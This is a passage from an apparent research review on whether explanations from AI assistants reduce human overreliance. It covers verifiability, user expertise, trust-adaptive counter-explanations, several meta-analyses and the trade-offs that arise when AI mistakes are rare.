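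Some explanations do reveal a serious flaw. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights something outside the lung. But the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment saw heatmaps that revealed this kind of flaw and were still misled.

Evaluative AI is one design meant to solve this problem. It presents evidence for and against several options without recommending any, so users have no single answer to defer to and have to weigh the evidence themselves. The dual explanations tested by Si and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues come close to this design. They led to less overreliance than ordinary explanations, but people also did worse when the AI was right.

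Developers could also test this premise before releasing a feature. They could show people explanations for outputs known to be right or wrong, without saying which, and ask how convincing each one is. If explanations for wrong outputs are as convincing as explanations for right ones, showing users explanations will probably increase overreliance.

### Checking costs less than doing the task

Fok and Weld's main claim is that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare this to the computer science problem of colouring the points in a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. The time needed to find a colouring can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once. A path through a maze is also easier to check than to find, which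 would explain why drawn paths reduced overreliance in hard mazes.

They support the claim with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier papers:

| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Comparisons | Did person and AI do better together than either alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Yes, in all five |
| No | 24 | In three, but people did so without explanations too |

The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could see the results when they did so. Written explanations appear in both rows. For example, they count as verifiable for trivia questions but not for one set of questions about long documents. A stronger test would have people who don't know the results rate the explanations, or would measure how long each one takes to check.

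Complementary performance is also a stricter standard than reducing overreliance. An explanation that cut overreliance from 80% to 60% would be useful even if the AI alone still did better than the person and AI together, but it would count as a failure in Fok and Weld's table.

Another objection is that evidence can help without verifying the AI's answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people who saw that the AI had been wrong about two similar cases had good reason to doubt its present answer, though this didn't prove the answer wrong. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can help by revealing a glaring error. They also treat verification as a matter of degree, and argue that a path covering 90% of a maze may still save enough effort to be useful. Treating verification this way makes their claim more plausible but harder to disprove, because almost any helpful explanation makes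 an answer a little easier to verify.

If the argument is broadly right, developers should concentrate on making answers easier to check. Users can check a claim against a linked 40-page document, but they are much more likely to do so if the relevant paragraph appears beside the claim. This only works for questions whose answers can be checked at the time, so it doesn't help with predictions such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

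### Users know enough to see the fault

Research on human groups suggests why knowledge matters. Fok and Weld cite work by the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos on when a group adopts a correct answer that one member has found. One condition is that the members who couldn't solve the problem know enough to recognize the solution. This is often true of mathematical puzzles, but not of questions of taste, which have no correct answer.

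Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks:

| | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% |

People were better than the AI at identifying birds but worse at judging reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They found the same pattern in their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The person and the AI together beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was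 better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Professional expertise doesn't guarantee protection against overreliance, as shown by the clinicians with heatmaps and the specialists who believed wrong database answers. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used the same method with laypeople and doctors. The laypeople answered school science questions and were right 67% of the time without AI. The doctors chose among four possible diagnoses and were right 74% of the time. Both groups received advice from a simulated AI that was wrong on about 29% of the questions. The doctors were less accurate when every AI diagnosis came with a supporting explanation than when they saw only the diagnosis and a confidence score.

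This study shows that people with relevant training can do worse with explanations, but it can't show whether doctors are easier or harder to mislead than laypeople, because the tasks were different. In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, example-based explanations also seemed to do the most harm to people who were fairly good at the task.

This premise often conflicts with the previous one. Checking saves the most effort when people can't easily do the task themselves, but those people are often less able to spot a fault. A large maze avoids the conflict because it is hard to solve, yet anyone can see whether a path crosses a wall. A medical diagnosis is hard to make and may be as hard to check.

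One way to improve people's knowledge is to tell them the right answer after each decision, so that they learn when the AI and its explanations are reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this effect in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions with such feedback. The table compares people using AI with the person or the AI alone, whichever was better:

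| | Estimates | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The difference is promising, but no experiment in the set varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. A positive effect here also doesn't mean the explanations caused it. In the beer-review task by Bansal and colleagues, people got feedback, and people and the AI together did better than either alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

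Feedback would also be hard to provide in a chat assistant. If its developers knew the right answer, they could show it to the user in the first place. They could offer a practice session with known answers, as the maze experiments did, but practice on recipes may teach users little about tax questions.

Afroogh and colleagues prefer expert testing to explanations. Expert testing would spare users a check they may not be able to do, but they would learn from it only how reliable the system is in general. Fok and Weld point out that if people use only an AI's past performance to decide whether to follow it, they and the AI together can't do better than whichever of them is better alone.

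### Users then reject the output

Fok and Weld note that people may find it easier to explain away a conflict between an explanation and their intuitions. The participant in the knowledge-graph study who believed that Google Chrome had no security flaws did this. High trust may make it more likely.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether adapting explanations to a person's trust could reduce overreliance. For each of 30 questions, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Overreliance here is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's wrong answer, among those where they had first disagreed with it.

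Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher. Trust may not have caused these differences, since a doctor who found the cases hard might both trust the AI more and follow it more often.

The researchers then used GPT-4o, now an old model, to write two kinds of explanation:

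- **When trust was below 5**, people saw a supporting explanation of three or four sentences.
- **When trust was above 8**, people saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong. For example, it might accept bronchitis as the likely diagnosis but mention another possibility.

At other times, people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, as the comparison group did throughout. The effects below are for the moments when trust was low or high, and the ranges cover three versions of the experiment:

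| | Targeted error | Total inappropriate reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation at low trust | Underreliance down 13–31% | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation at high trust | Overreliance down 10–23% | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |

Total inappropriate reliance is the overreliance rate plus the underreliance rate. Its largest fall, 38%, came from giving supporting explanations to people who trusted the AI too little to use it well, so that figure does not measure how far explanations reduce overreliance. The figures for counter-explanations are more relevant and suggest a smaller but useful effect.

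Showing either kind of explanation for every question was generally less helpful than showing it selectively. When the AI overstated its confidence, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they saw no explanation. Users may stop reading warnings that appear every time.

Part of the effect may come from slowing people down. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making their final choice. In a separate test, a 10-second pause after the AI's answer, with no explanation, reduced overreliance when people's trust was high. But when trust was low, showing a message for 10 seconds before the answer to say that the AI was thinking didn't help.

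The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and now old. When trust was high, overreliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Each condition in this test had only 30 people.

An assistant in ordinary use would need a measure of how much its user trusts it. In these experiments, people reported their trust after every question, which few users would tolerate outside a study. The researchers tried five ways to estimate trust instead, such as using the AI's accuracy over the last five questions. The best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust, and none reliably identified when trust was very high or low.

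A trust rating of 9 out of 10 is overtrust in an AI that is right 64% of the time but may be reasonable in one that is right 99% of the time. With a fixed trust threshold, users of the more accurate AI would get many reasons to doubt correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the assistant's ability, which would come closer to measuring overtrust.

Rejecting a wrong answer doesn't guarantee a right one either. A traveller who correctly rejects the Corvina may still choose another noisy hotel. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Both people reject every mistake. The one who is right 80% of the time without the AI reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% accuracy with it, while the one who is right 50% of the time reaches 55%.

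### What the pooled results add

Two meta-analyses compare AI outputs with and without explanations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27. Both measured how accurately people sorted cases into categories.

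Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. This analysis and the team's 2024 one cover AI help both with and without explanations. The table gives *g*, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Compared with the person alone | Compared with AI output without explanation | Compared with the better of person and AI |
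|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | – |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | – | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | – | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The middle column isolates the effect of explanations, which is close to zero. If people's accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a *g* of 0.09 would be a gain of about 1.4 points. Even this may be too high, because Haag found larger effects in studies with a higher risk of bias. Without the riskiest studies, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

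Haag also compared types of explanation and found an effect of 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for example-based ones and −0.02 for counterfactual ones, which show what would have changed the output. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = .49). The interval for example-based explanations ran from −0.14 to 0.27, so either a modest benefit or a modest harm is possible.

Effects can also differ widely between studies even when their average is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could be between −0.59 and 0.74. Some explanations may help a lot and others may do substantial harm, as we would expect from the five premises.

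The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues seem to conflict on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, and the researchers suggested that the field might give them less attention. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations (p = .002). But this result is exploratory, comes from comparing different experiments, and measures gains against the person working alone. Explanations would produce this kind of gain if they made people defer to an AI that performs better than they do.

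None of these four analyses pooled measures of overreliance, which can increase even as accuracy rises. The pooled results are good evidence against a large average benefit, but they can't show whether explanations reduce overreliance.

### When mistakes are rare

In most experiments so far, the AI was wrong in between a sixth and a half of cases. Current assistants make far fewer mistakes on many everyday questions, so users who behave the same way would catch fewer mistakes and reject more right answers.

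Suppose an explanation leads users to reject 30% of the wrong outputs they would otherwise have accepted, and 5% of the right ones. In 1,000 outputs, the results would be:

| | Wrong outputs | Mistakes caught | Right outputs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong 30% of the time | 300 | 90 | 35 |
| AI wrong 1% of the time | 10 | 3 | about 50 |

With the less accurate AI, the explanation catches more than two mistakes for every right output it costs. With the more accurate one, it costs more than 16 right outputs for each mistake it catches. In general, the explanation is worth showing if

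> e · c · H > (1 − e) · f · h

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of mistakes that the explanation leads users to catch, and *f* is the share of right outputs it leads them to reject. *H* is the harm of accepting a wrong output and *h* is the harm of rejecting a right one. This assumes that checking costs nothing and that people who reject a wrong output avoid the harm.

With the figures above and equal harms, the explanation is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 14% of the time. If accepting a wrong output is 20 times as harmful, the threshold drops to about 0.8%. Explanations from the same assistant, with the same error rate, could therefore be worthwhile for drug doses but not for film trivia. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that it may make sense to involve people in radiology or bail decisions if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even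 where the AI is more accurate on average.

Users will probably behave differently when mistakes are rare. They will trust an assistant more if it is nearly always right, and doctors with high trust accepted more wrong diagnoses. Users who check 50 answers without finding a mistake also have little reason to check the next one. They may therefore become less attentive as accuracy rises, although the experiment with doctors didn't vary how accurate the AI was.

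The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot. In many experiments, researchers decided when a simulated AI would be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason's program made mistakes at random, regardless of how hard the question was, so it could make mistakes that a real AI wouldn't. As real assistants improve, their obvious mistakes are likely to disappear first, and the explanations for the rest may look as good as those for right answers.

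Explanations could help more on harder tasks. People now ask assistants to do work that would take a person hours, so a good way of checking the result could save far more time than it did in a short experiment. The maze results suggest that explanations can help most when the task is hard but checking stays easy. Some current tasks are also hard enough that an assistant may still be wrong as often as the AIs in the experiments were, so the older findings are more likely to apply to those tasks.

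The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some evidence that the broad pattern still holds with generative AI, since people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. But it doesn't separate systems by error rate, and the published experiments it covers often tested outdated models.

Studying rare mistakes takes many participants. To observe 300 wrong outputs per condition from an AI that is wrong 25% of the time, researchers need 1,200 decisions, or 40 people making 30 each. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, they need 15,000 decisions, or 500 people. This gives researchers a practical reason to use inaccurate AIs, but doing so leaves a gap in the evidence about the assistants people use.

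One possible solution is to interrupt users only when a mistake is fairly likely. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they would probably improve the decision. Suppose an assistant makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and can flag 30 answers that include 5 of them. One in six of the flagged answers would be wrong, which is close to the error rates in the experiments and just above the 14% threshold. Users would have good reason to check those answers carefully. The other five mistakes would be among the 970 unflagged answers, which users might trust more because they came without a warning.
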